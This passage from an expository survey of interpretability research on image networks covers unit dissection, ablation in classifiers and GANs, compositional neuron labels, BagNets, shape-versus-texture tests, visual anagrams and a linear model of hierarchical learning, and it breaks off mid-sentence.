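Each unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues widened the active region to the top 1%. They also replaced the human outlines with a segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to each of 1,825 concepts. This let them score pictures that no person had outlined, including generated ones.

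Suppose the test pictures have 100,000 positions, so a unit is active at 1,000 of them. Aeroplanes cover 1,500 positions, and the unit is active at 300 of these. The union is 1,000 + 1,500 − 300 = 2,200, and the IoU is 300/2,200, or about 0.14.

The cut-off of 0.04 is very low for small concepts but strict for large ones. For a unit active at 1,000 positions, an overlap of about 77 with a concept that also covers 1,000 positions reaches the cut-off, even though over nine tenths of the unit's active region lies elsewhere. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 10. If sky covers 25,000 positions, the same unit scores only 1,000/25,000, or exactly 0.04, even when it is active only on sky. A low score can therefore come from a unit that matches the concept poorly or from one that is active only on that concept. Comparisons between networks are safer than the detector counts themselves, since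 Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

The method also can't find a concept that isn't on the list. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, compared the automatic labels with people's descriptions of 512 units in a generator of living rooms. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a confident label, and a majority of raters accepted the label for 149 of them. Some of the 47 units without a confident label respond to things the list leaves out, such as the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. For one of the five units whose labels were rejected, people saw sofas in the 20 pictures that activated it most, while the automatic method checked 1,000 pictures and found mostly ceilings.

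### Objects in the classifier, parts in the generator

The classifier in the 2020 study is VGG-16, trained on Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene categories. The generator is a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens. Bau and colleagues scored every convolutional layer of both. The table lists the number of different concepts that units match for the classifier, but the number of matching units for the generator, so only the balance between the columns can be compared across the two networks.

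| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, two layers before the last convolutional layer | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| VGG-16, last convolutional layer | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| Progressive GAN, layer 5 | 19 | 41 | 1 | 6 |

In the classifier, the number of part units peaks two layers before the number of object units, as we would expect if later layers assemble objects from parts. The counts alone don't establish this, because nobody traced the weights between these layers. Object unit 150 fires on aeroplanes, although Places365 has no aeroplane category, only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network was not trained on. A simple threshold on the unit's activation separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

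The generator has the most object and part units in its middle layers, where parts outnumber objects. The two networks probably differ because of what each still has to do after the layer in question. The classifier only has to name the scene, and detecting a bed helps with that wherever its legs are. The generator still has to draw the oven, so it has to place the top and the bottom. Resolution can't explain the difference, because the two layers have grids of similar size, 14×14 and 16×16.

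However, "part" has an unusual meaning here. To find more part units, Bau and colleagues divided the box around each object into top, bottom, left and right halves and counted each half as a part. With 335 object classes, these halves make up about 1,340 of the 1,452 parts on the list. A unit that fires on the upper half of ovens indicates position inside an object, which is weaker evidence for a part-of relation than a unit for oven doors would be. The classifier's units were compared against the same list and still matched more objects than parts, so the list alone did not produce the contrast.

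### Removing a ski resort's snow, mountains, houses and trees

Researchers already disagreed about whether single units matter when Bau's group turned to ablation. Morcos and colleagues had found that removing a unit devoted to one category did no more harm to overall accuracy than removing other units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed this but showed that removing one unit can greatly reduce accuracy for particular categories. Removing a single "bed" unit from an AlexNet trained on scenes lowered accuracy over all 365 categories from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" category by 50 points.

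Bau and colleagues extended this to groups of units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. They ranked the 512 units by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts in the training photographs, then tested groups of them on new photographs. The network had to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two sides weighted equally, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

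| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other categories behaved the same way. Removing a category's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points. This is good evidence that the network builds its scene categories from object detectors. The results are less informative about what remains after the removal, because a network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50%.

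An earlier test by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the damage depends on which units are removed, not only on how many. In AlexNet, removing the ten most important units for a category lowered accuracy on that category by more than 40 points on average, while removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference. Bau and colleagues found similar evidence without removing any units. They altered a ski resort photograph too slightly for people to notice, and the classifier labeled it "bedroom". The snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where there were none. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most were those already identified as important for the original category and the false one.

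The units that matter to many categories also tend to be the ones that best match a named concept. Units that detect trees and snow help the network recognise many kinds of scene, so these scene categories share components, as words share letters, without needing a common parent concept.

### Trees that disappear and doors that need a wall

To measure what a group of units does in a generator, Bau and colleagues split the activations of one layer into the chosen units and the rest, $r$. If $f$ stands for the remaining layers, the pictures after ablation and after insertion are

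$$x_{\text{off}} = f(0, r) \qquad x_{\text{on}} = f(k, r)$$

where $k$ is a fixed high value, in the 2018 study the units' average activation at places where the object appears. The causal effect is the object's average area in $x_{\text{on}}$ minus its average area in $x_{\text{off}}$, divided by its usual area. If trees normally cover 6% of a picture, and the intervention can raise this to 12% or lower it to 3%, the effect is (12 − 3)/6 = 1.5.

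In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a network that generates pictures of churches. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them. The researchers take this as a strong sign that the generator computes more of the building than it shows. But later layers could also fill in a plausible wall from its surroundings once the tree signal is gone, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

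Some objects are harder to remove than others. In generated conference rooms, ablating 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows but only shrank the tables and chairs. Windows were hard to remove from bedrooms, where paintings sometimes took their place. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects are optional, since a conference room needs chairs. A simpler explanation is that 20 units may be too few for some objects. In a generator of living rooms, 65 units in one layer match sofas. Ablation itself does not necessarily make images less realistic. Ablating 20 random units barely changed a standard measure of realism, from 43.16 to 43.17 (lower is better), and ablating 20 units that people had linked to visible flaws improved it to 27.14.

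To insert doors, the researchers forced 20 door units on at one position in layer 4 of the church generator, and repeated this at every position in 10,000 pictures. On buildings, a door often appeared, with a size, style and angle that suited the wall. The best place to add one was where a window already existed. The same activations produced almost nothing in trees or sky.

So the door units don't hold a finished door. They contribute a signal that later layers turn into one if the surroundings fit. A toy version, with invented numbers, is

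$$\text{door drawn} = \text{ReLU}(\text{door signal} + \text{wall signal} - 7).$$

A door signal of 5 gives a result of 2 on a wall with a signal of 4, but 0 in the sky, where the wall signal is 0. Bau and colleagues followed the inserted signal through the network and found that it kept growing up to layer 12, and grew more near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppress it.

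The generator has therefore learned a relation between objects that a list of object units would miss. The results fit a simple rule, that doors appear where the training pictures had doors or things like them. They don't show that the generator learned the part-of relation, because the best spots for doors were windows, and a door is part of a building but not of a window. Bau and colleagues also built a painting tool on these units that let users replace a steeple with a dome, an early version of the feature edits that researchers now make in diffusion models.

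### Layout first, colour last

What the generator's units represent also changes from layer to layer. In a Progressive GAN for living rooms, Bau and colleagues found almost no object units in the first layer, many in layers 4 to 7, and mostly units for materials, edges and colours from layer 10 on. In *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) used a different method and found a similar order in StyleGAN. A Progressive GAN receives its random numbers only at the first layer, but StyleGAN feeds a version of them into every layer, so researchers can change the version one layer receives without changing the others.

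Yang and colleagues generated 500,000 scenes and used existing classifiers to score them for properties such as "indoor lighting". For each property, they took the 2,000 highest-scoring and 2,000 lowest-scoring pictures and found the flat boundary that best separated the random inputs that produced them. They then moved new inputs across the boundary and measured how far the score rose. This test matters because a boundary can exist even for properties the generator doesn't control. For example, a generator of bedrooms had a boundary for "railroad" with 72.3% accuracy.

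They applied the push to a few of StyleGAN's 14 layers at a time. Room layout responded best in layers 1 and 2, objects in layers 3 to 6, attributes such as lighting in layers 7 to 12, and colour in the last two. Participants in a user study picked the first group of layers for layout 95% of the time, the second for objects 90% of the time, the third for attributes 85% of the time, and the last for colour 75% of the time. Turning a living room into a bedroom through the object layers changed sofas into beds and pillows, while the ceiling, the floor and a lamp mostly stayed.

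This is an order of decisions, though Yang and colleagues call it a semantic hierarchy. Layout is neither a part of a sofa nor a broader kind of sofa. StyleGAN's architecture may also explain much of the order. Its first layers work on a grid of 4×4 positions, which is too coarse for anything except layout, and its last layers work at full resolution, where little besides fine detail is left to change. One of the team's own tests supports this reading, because pushing along the direction for lighting or colour at the first two layers changed only the layout.

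The evidence is also limited because the layout classifier works only indoors and the boundaries have to be flat. BigGAN, another generator that takes input at every layer, gave a similar result for attributes, which responded best in its upper six layers.

### Single units or combinations of units

The dissection results all depend on the assumption that a single unit is the right thing to label. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by rotating the activations of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the 256 old ones. The next layer can undo a rotation, so accuracy need not change, but the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Nameable concepts therefore match single units far better than they match random directions.

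Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, traced this to ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. Later weights can undo a reordering or positive rescaling of the units made before the ReLU, but they can't undo a rotation. In layers with no ReLU on their output, in an altered ResNet-50 and the newer network ConvNeXt, rotation no longer reduced the number of interpretable units. The vectors that a vision transformer passes from layer to layer have no ReLU on them either, so by the same reasoning its single units should be no more interpretable than other directions.

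Outperforming a random direction is also a weak test of how well a single unit represents a concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a weighted combination of AlexNet's units for each of 682 concepts and compared it with the best single unit. The combination outlined the concept at least as well in 75.7% of cases in the fifth layer and 91.6% in the first. The best single unit for "dog" missed the dog in many photographs because its activation never crossed the threshold. Units also helped represent several concepts at once. One fired on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it could be part of a broader concept of farm animals.

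Fong and Vedaldi then asked which concepts use similar combinations, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When the task was to outline the dog, the concepts nearest to dog were cat (0.81) and horse (0.73), closely followed by muzzle. When the task was only to decide whether the picture contained a dog, they were muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65) and tail (0.52). The same layer of the same network looked organised more by kind in the first test and more by part in the second. This makes sense, since a dog's pixels resemble a cat's, and a picture of a dog usually includes its muzzle. But we can't tell from closeness alone which relation connects two features.

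### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still labelled units one at a time, but with combinations of concepts. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Their search starts with the best single concepts, joins them to others with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats these steps until the formulas reach ten concepts. Average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099. Some rise was certain because the search can always keep a shorter formula, but individual cases are convincing. Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula includes pitches, baseball fields and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17.

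Unit 106 seems to represent a broader concept, such as "sports field", that the vocabulary had no word for. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% combined concepts meaningfully, while 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 combined related concepts and 28 combined unrelated concepts that share a visual feature. For example, the unit labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails. The other ten narrowed a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

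The formulas describe when a unit fires, not how the network computes its response. A unit labelled "tennis court OR baseball field" might add up the outputs of two earlier detectors, or it might respond to white lines on flat ground. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their labels as causal proof. Their formulas also leave out spatial relations such as "above" and "below", so they couldn't capture how parts are arranged in InceptionV1's car unit.

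Still, some formulas predicted mistakes. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the category "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a swimming hole blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto", and several other networks made the same error. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but only in the network they had studied.

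Later researchers mostly tried to loosen the fixed vocabulary and thresholds. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) finds formulas for the whole range of a unit's activations, where earlier methods used only the highest. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that the lowest activations often get labels such as "sky OR blue", and that networks with random, untrained weights get similar labels at every activation level, so a label alone doesn't show that a unit has learned anything. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to draw the concept outlines, so that users can add their own concepts.

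With open vocabularies, labelling methods can again confuse parts with wholes. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) measures how often a method labels a detector of car mirrors "car", and finds that a method that accounts for position does this much less. *LINE* (2026) tests its labels by editing the photograph instead of the network. An image editor removes only the named object, such as a barometer, and the unit's activation falls if the label is right. The network runs normally on an ordinary-looking picture, but the test doesn't show what later layers do with the unit.

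## Rearranged objects: does the arrangement of parts matter to a classifier?

The dog-head and car circuits in InceptionV1 respond to where parts are as well as which parts are present. But a network containing such units can still classify images by adding up bits of fur and wheel wherever they appear. Several influential papers between 2018 and 2022 argued that classifiers do roughly this. Their results bear on three claims of increasing strength, and evidence for one is not evidence for a stronger one. The weakest claim is that local evidence is enough to score well on a benchmark such as ImageNet. The second is that a particular network uses only local evidence. The strongest is that image networks in general cannot represent how parts are arranged.

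### A vote among small patches

The best argument for local evidence is a network that can't use anything else. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, made one by altering ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier. They replaced most of its 3×3 grids of weights with 1×1 grids, which don't combine neighbouring positions. In the three versions of the altered network, called BagNets, no unit receives information from a region wider than 9, 17 or 33 pixels. A BagNet turns each patch $p_i$ of that size into 2,048 numbers, $h(p_i)$, and multiplies them by weights $w_c$ to get the patch's evidence for class $c$. The score for the class is the average over all $N$ patches:

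$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c \cdot h(p_i)$$

The formula does not include the patches' positions. Suppose a picture has nine patches, and the evidence for "bicycle" is 5 for a wheel, 4 for the frame, 3 for the saddle and 0 for a blank wall. A bicycle in front of a wall scores (5 + 5 + 4 + 3)/9, or about 1.9. If we shuffle the patches so that the saddle sits under a wheel, the score is still 1.9. Five loose wheels and four patches of blank wall score 25/9, or about 2.8, which is higher than the score for the real bicycle. The loose wheels are Brendel and Bethge's example, but the numbers are invented. In a real BagNet the patches overlap, so cutting up a photograph also changes the patches that lie across the cuts.

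In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) report the accuracy of all three versions on ImageNet. They also trained and tested the three versions on a copy of ImageNet in which software had repainted each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This replaces the textures but mostly keeps the large shapes. The table shows how often the right category was among the network's five highest-scoring categories.

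| Network | Widest region a unit can use | Share of the picture | ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9×9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17×17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33×33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | – | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Patches that each cover about 2% of the picture are enough to come within 6.5 points of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but the gap is 30 points on the repainted pictures. The claim that local evidence suffices has held up for ImageNet, but it does not extend to the repainted pictures. Some of the local evidence isn't part of the object. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Other tasks depend even less on arrangement. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026)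 reports that a ResNet-50 trained to tell which generator made a picture was right 99.4% of the time when the picture was shuffled in 32-pixel squares, and 92.5% of the time with 8-pixel squares.

Brendel and Bethge also suspected that ordinary classifiers work much like BagNets. In a BagNet, hiding two distant patches lowers a score by exactly the sum of what hiding each one alone would do. To test other networks, they hid about a quarter of each picture, first patch by patch and then all at once, and compared the total drop in score. In VGG-16, patches more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted, but distant patches interacted more in deeper networks such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. VGG-16 also correctly classified 79.4% of pictures that a texture algorithm had scrambled, compared with 90.1% of the originals. The claim that a network uses only local evidence is therefore true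 of BagNets by design, roughly true of VGG-16, and was already less true of the better classifiers of 2019.

### Cats with elephant skin and mismatched silhouettes

In a better-known experiment, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. InceptionV1 chose the shape 31.2% of the time, despite its position-dependent circuits. The architecture doesn't force a preference for texture, since ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time after training on the repainted pictures.

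The test measures whether networks and people classify an image by shape or by texture when the two conflict, and its design favoured texture in the networks and shape in the people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the textures taken from other images included colours and parts of outlines, and filled the background as well as the object. The people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category.

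Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested arrangement more directly in 2022 by cutting black silhouettes across the middle, flipping the lower half and rejoining the halves. Baker's 2022 dataset, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception*, covers whole shapes, fragmented shapes and these "Frankensteins". According to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*, the Frankensteins confused people but not convolutional networks. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) adds that changes meant to make the networks more brain-like didn't help, and quotes Elder's guess that networks would need to train on tasks beyond naming categories. An earlier paper by Baker and other colleagues, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), went further, concluding that networks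 trained to recognise objects "do not appear to represent global shape at all".

Good accuracy on rearranged pictures doesn't show that a classifier ignores arrangement. Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces. People, who do perceive arrangement, still kept 76% of their usual accuracy because they had enough other evidence. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28%, but this doesn't prove that it relies on arrangement, because shuffling also breaks edges. The pieces were about 37 pixels wide, so only about one 33-pixel window in fifty avoids every cut. Even a BagNet, which ignores how such windows are arranged, should therefore do badly. A modern training recipe raised ResNet-50's figure to 62%.

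### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test, using pairs of pictures made from the same sixteen square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network that uses only the pieces must classify both pictures the same way.

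They made the pictures with a diffusion model, adapting an earlier technique for optical illusions. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the current canvas $z$ for a prompt that asks for a wolf. The software then rearranges the canvas into the second order, an operation written $\Pi$, and the model estimates the noise again for a prompt that asks for an elephant. Finally, the software moves the second estimate back into the first order and adds the two:

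$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{wolf}}(z) + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon_{\text{elephant}}(\Pi(z))\big)$$

Removing this combined noise makes the image look slightly more like a wolf in one arrangement and slightly more like an elephant in the other. The process first produces a 64×64-pixel image, which a second round of diffusion enlarges to 256×256. Both prompts ask for simple black paint on a grey background, so colour and texture don't help distinguish the two animals.

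The main set has 72 pairs drawn from nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which the network names both animals correctly. If a pair shows a wolf and an elephant, a network that answers "wolf" for both gets one picture right but no credit for the pair. Random guessing would score 1 in 81, or 1.2%.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. In the table, ImageNet accuracy is the share of images for which a network's highest-scoring category is correct. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, like CLIP, learn from pictures with captions.

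| Network | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Both animals right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | labels | not given | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B/16 with rotary positions | labels | not given | 51.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | pictures alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | captions | not given | 77.8% |

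These results show that some image networks represent arrangement. The best networks approached the score of people who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. SigLIP solves more than three times as many pairs as the label-trained ViT-B/16, even though the two have the same basic architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy. We can't detect this difference from ImageNet accuracy, as the BagNet results would lead us to expect.

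With 72 pairs, each pair accounts for 1.4 percentage points of a network's score, so small gaps between networks mean little. The ranking is more reliable, because when Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99.

A network might also use the new edges where two pieces meet as a shortcut. The low BagNet scores are evidence against this, because BagNet patches lie across many of these seams and include the edges. The scores also help address a smaller problem. Doshi and colleagues trimmed a 16-pixel border from each picture before testing, leaving the central 224×224 pixels, so the two pictures in a pair no longer contain exactly the same material. But the scores only rule out cues up to 33 pixels wide. A network could still recognise some animals from a region 100 pixels wide that covers two or three pieces, without using the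 whole outline.

The pieces are not animal parts either. The same brushstrokes might form an ear in the wolf and a toe in the elephant, and Doshi and colleagues say that the test does not directly probe how networks combine parts. A high score shows that the network's classification depends on how the pieces are arranged, not that the network has features for an ear and a head and represents the ear as part of the head. *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) gives a reason to distinguish good performance from having such features. It describes a network that was nearly perfect on new combinations of shape, colour and movement. The network's last hidden layer showed that this success came from a bias built in for that task, not from reusable features.

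### Training or architecture

Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to how a model is trained. DINOv2's student network has to match its teacher network's output from smaller crops of the picture, which trains it to relate a piece to the whole. Models trained on captions also learn from descriptions of the whole picture. Another kind of self-supervised training, predicting hidden pixels, wasn't enough on its own to give a high score.

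Preferring shape over texture is different from being sensitive to how parts are arranged. Training on repainted pictures, training on slightly altered pictures designed to fool the network, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all made networks choose shape over texture more often, but none of these methods raised the anagram score much. Across the 86 networks, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

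Architecture also matters. Attention on its own ignores the order of the patches, so a vision transformer needs a signal for position. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned vector for each position to the patch tokens before the first layer. Rotary encoding instead rotates the vectors that attention compares, in every layer, by angles that depend on each patch's row and column, so the comparison depends on how far apart two patches are. Among networks trained only on labels, those with rotary encoding scored 51.4%, against 23.6% for the standard version. If their training was otherwise alike, rotary encoding closed about half of the gap to SigLIP without captions or a teacher network.

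### Blocking attention between distant patches

To find out how DINOv2-B/14 solves anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches each patch token could attend to. The network divides a picture into 16×16 patches. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, and in the other, only to patches further away. They applied the restriction to one layer at a time and always let the class token attend everywhere.

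Restricting attention to nearby patches in the middle layers changed the class token a great deal and sharply lowered the anagram score. Restricting it to distant patches changed almost nothing. Blocking distant patches mattered less in the standard ViT-B/16, which does poorly on anagrams. When Doshi and colleagues blocked attention to distant patches in many layers at once, blocking it in the middle layers again did the most harm in DINOv2 models of all four sizes.

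They conclude that attention beyond two patches is both necessary and sufficient. The experiment supports necessity better than sufficiency, because the other layers could still pass local information along. The two conditions also remove very different numbers of connections. A patch in the middle of the grid has 13 patches within two steps, counting itself, so the near-only condition removes 243 of its 256 connections, while the far-only condition removes only 13. A comparison that left each patch 13 distant connections would separate the effect of distance from the effect of how many connections remain. Two steps is only 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram piece, so the near-only condition also interferes with combining information within a single piece.

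A second analysis avoids these problems because it changes nothing in the network. Doshi and colleagues compared pairs of pictures that had all the same pieces but showed different animals with pairs that showed the same animal but shared no pieces. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, shared pieces made two pictures' activations more alike. A shared animal began to have this effect just past the middle of the network, and by the last layers shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces still mattered more than a shared animal in the last layer. This looks like a real change from pieces to wholes inside EVA-CLIP, although similarity alone doesn't show which features are responsible for it.

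### Several parts together, or any one of several sets

How many parts a network needs is a separate question from where those parts are. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 squares and blurred most of the squares. They searched for the smallest sets of clear squares that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. They then removed squares from each set one at a time and counted the resulting subsets that kept at least 50% of the original confidence.

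For example, a set of eight squares has 8 subsets of seven squares, 28 of six, 56 of five and 70 of four. The set adds all 162 to the count if confidence stays above half until fewer than four squares are left, but at most 8 if removing any two squares brings confidence down to half or less.

| Network | Sets found per photograph | Squares per set | Subsets above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
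| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S taught by a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |

The convolutional network with newer training can classify an image from any of many small sets of squares, such as those showing a bird's head and wing or its tail and feet, but its confidence drops quickly when a square is removed from the set. The transformers use more squares jointly, and their confidence drops gradually as squares are removed. A transformer trained to copy a convolutional network behaves like that network.

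Normalisation, a routine step that rescales activations, caused most of the difference, although Jiang and colleagues had expected attention to explain it. Transformers usually rescale across all of a layer's channels, while older convolutional networks rescale each channel separately. Switching a version of Swin-T to per-channel rescaling cut its count from 4,276 to 943. The researchers attribute this drop to a few large activations, which can dominate when the network rescales each channel separately.

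Jiang and colleagues use "compositional" in a different sense, to describe networks that lose confidence gradually as squares of the image are removed. They never moved the squares, so their results don't show whether arrangement matters. A BagNet, which adds up separate votes from image patches, could also lose confidence gradually and count as compositional in this sense, even though shuffling the patches doesn't change its output.

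### Moving position instead of pixels

Shuffling a picture damages edges, and anagrams are an unusual kind of painting. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) disturbed arrangement without changing the pixels of ordinary photographs. They trained sparse autoencoders on an early layer of four transformers that add position vectors at the start. In each model, about 20 of 3,840 features encoded position, most of them active in a band of one or two rows or columns. When the researchers moved these features between patches, ImageNet accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points, more than in matched controls.

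The four models include a label-trained transformer of the kind that does poorly on anagrams, and even this network uses more than an unordered collection of patches. However, the swap separates neighbouring parts as well as distant ones, so the loss could come largely from broken relations between adjacent patches, and solving anagrams requires more than those relations. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tracks position and content separately and finds that networks with high anagram scores keep position information intact into deeper layers, while long-range attention adds context to each patch's content.

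*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested more specific kinds of arrangement. It trained simple readouts to tell which region of a picture is the object and which is the background, then applied them to artificial shapes. In most of the transformers, the readouts tended to label a region as the object if another region surrounded it or if it bulged outwards. Both properties depend on the whole outline. The evidence for symmetry and parallel edges was less clear, because simple baselines sometimes did about as well.

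Systems that combine an image network with a language model can also use arrangement. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to find a T among Ls, which have the same two strokes arranged differently. With up to 32 letters, Claude was right every time and GPT-5.5 was right at least 96% of the time. This test is weaker than it seems, because the letters can be told apart by the point where the strokes meet, which fits in a small window. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed information about spatial order from the image network's output, which made several such systems much worse at questions about where objects are. It did not consistently lower accuracy for Pixtral, which was already poor at these questions.

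## ImageNet classes: how related categories are grouped and which distinctions are learned first

A classifier can detect exactly how an animal's parts are arranged without having any connection between its corgi feature and its beagle feature. ImageNet's labels don't require one. The training loss depends only on the probability the network gives the correct category, so mistaking a Pembroke corgi for a beagle raises the loss as much as mistaking it for a teapot.

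Networks trained this way nevertheless group related categories. They may have learned something like the kind-of relation, or they may only be grouping images that look alike, since corgis and beagles both have fur and muzzles and tend to stand on grass. If the groups follow appearance, they match WordNet only where related categories look alike. Dog breeds can't show which explanation is right because they are both related and similar in appearance. A better test uses categories that look unlike their relatives, such as a green lizard, which is related to a horse but looks more like a leaf.

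### Why broad distinctions can come first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out exactly how a simple network learns a hierarchy of categories. The input $x$ identifies only which item is present, such as "canary", and the network has to output the item's properties. It has two layers of weights and no ReLU, so its output is $W^2W^1x$. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the squared error.

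A small table, adapted from one of their examples, is enough to show the result.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its singular value $s$ measures how strongly the two are associated. We can find the squared singular values by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, and the canary shares two of its three with the salmon and one with each plant. For the split between animals and plants, we add the canary's own three properties to the two it shares with the salmon, then subtract the one it shares with each plant, which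 gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For the split between canary and salmon, we subtract the two shared properties from the canary's three, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. For the pattern common to all four items, we add all the counts, which gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7.

Let $a$ be the strength that the network has learned for a mode so far. If the weights start out small, $a$ grows according to

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a),$$

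where $\tau$ is a constant set by the learning rate and the number of examples. The factor $a$ is there because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights, which are tiny at first. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as $a$ approaches $s$. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

The starting strength $a_0$ is the same for every mode, but the early growth rate is proportional to $s$, so stronger modes rise first. With $a_0 = 0.001$, the four modes of the table reach half their final strength at these times:

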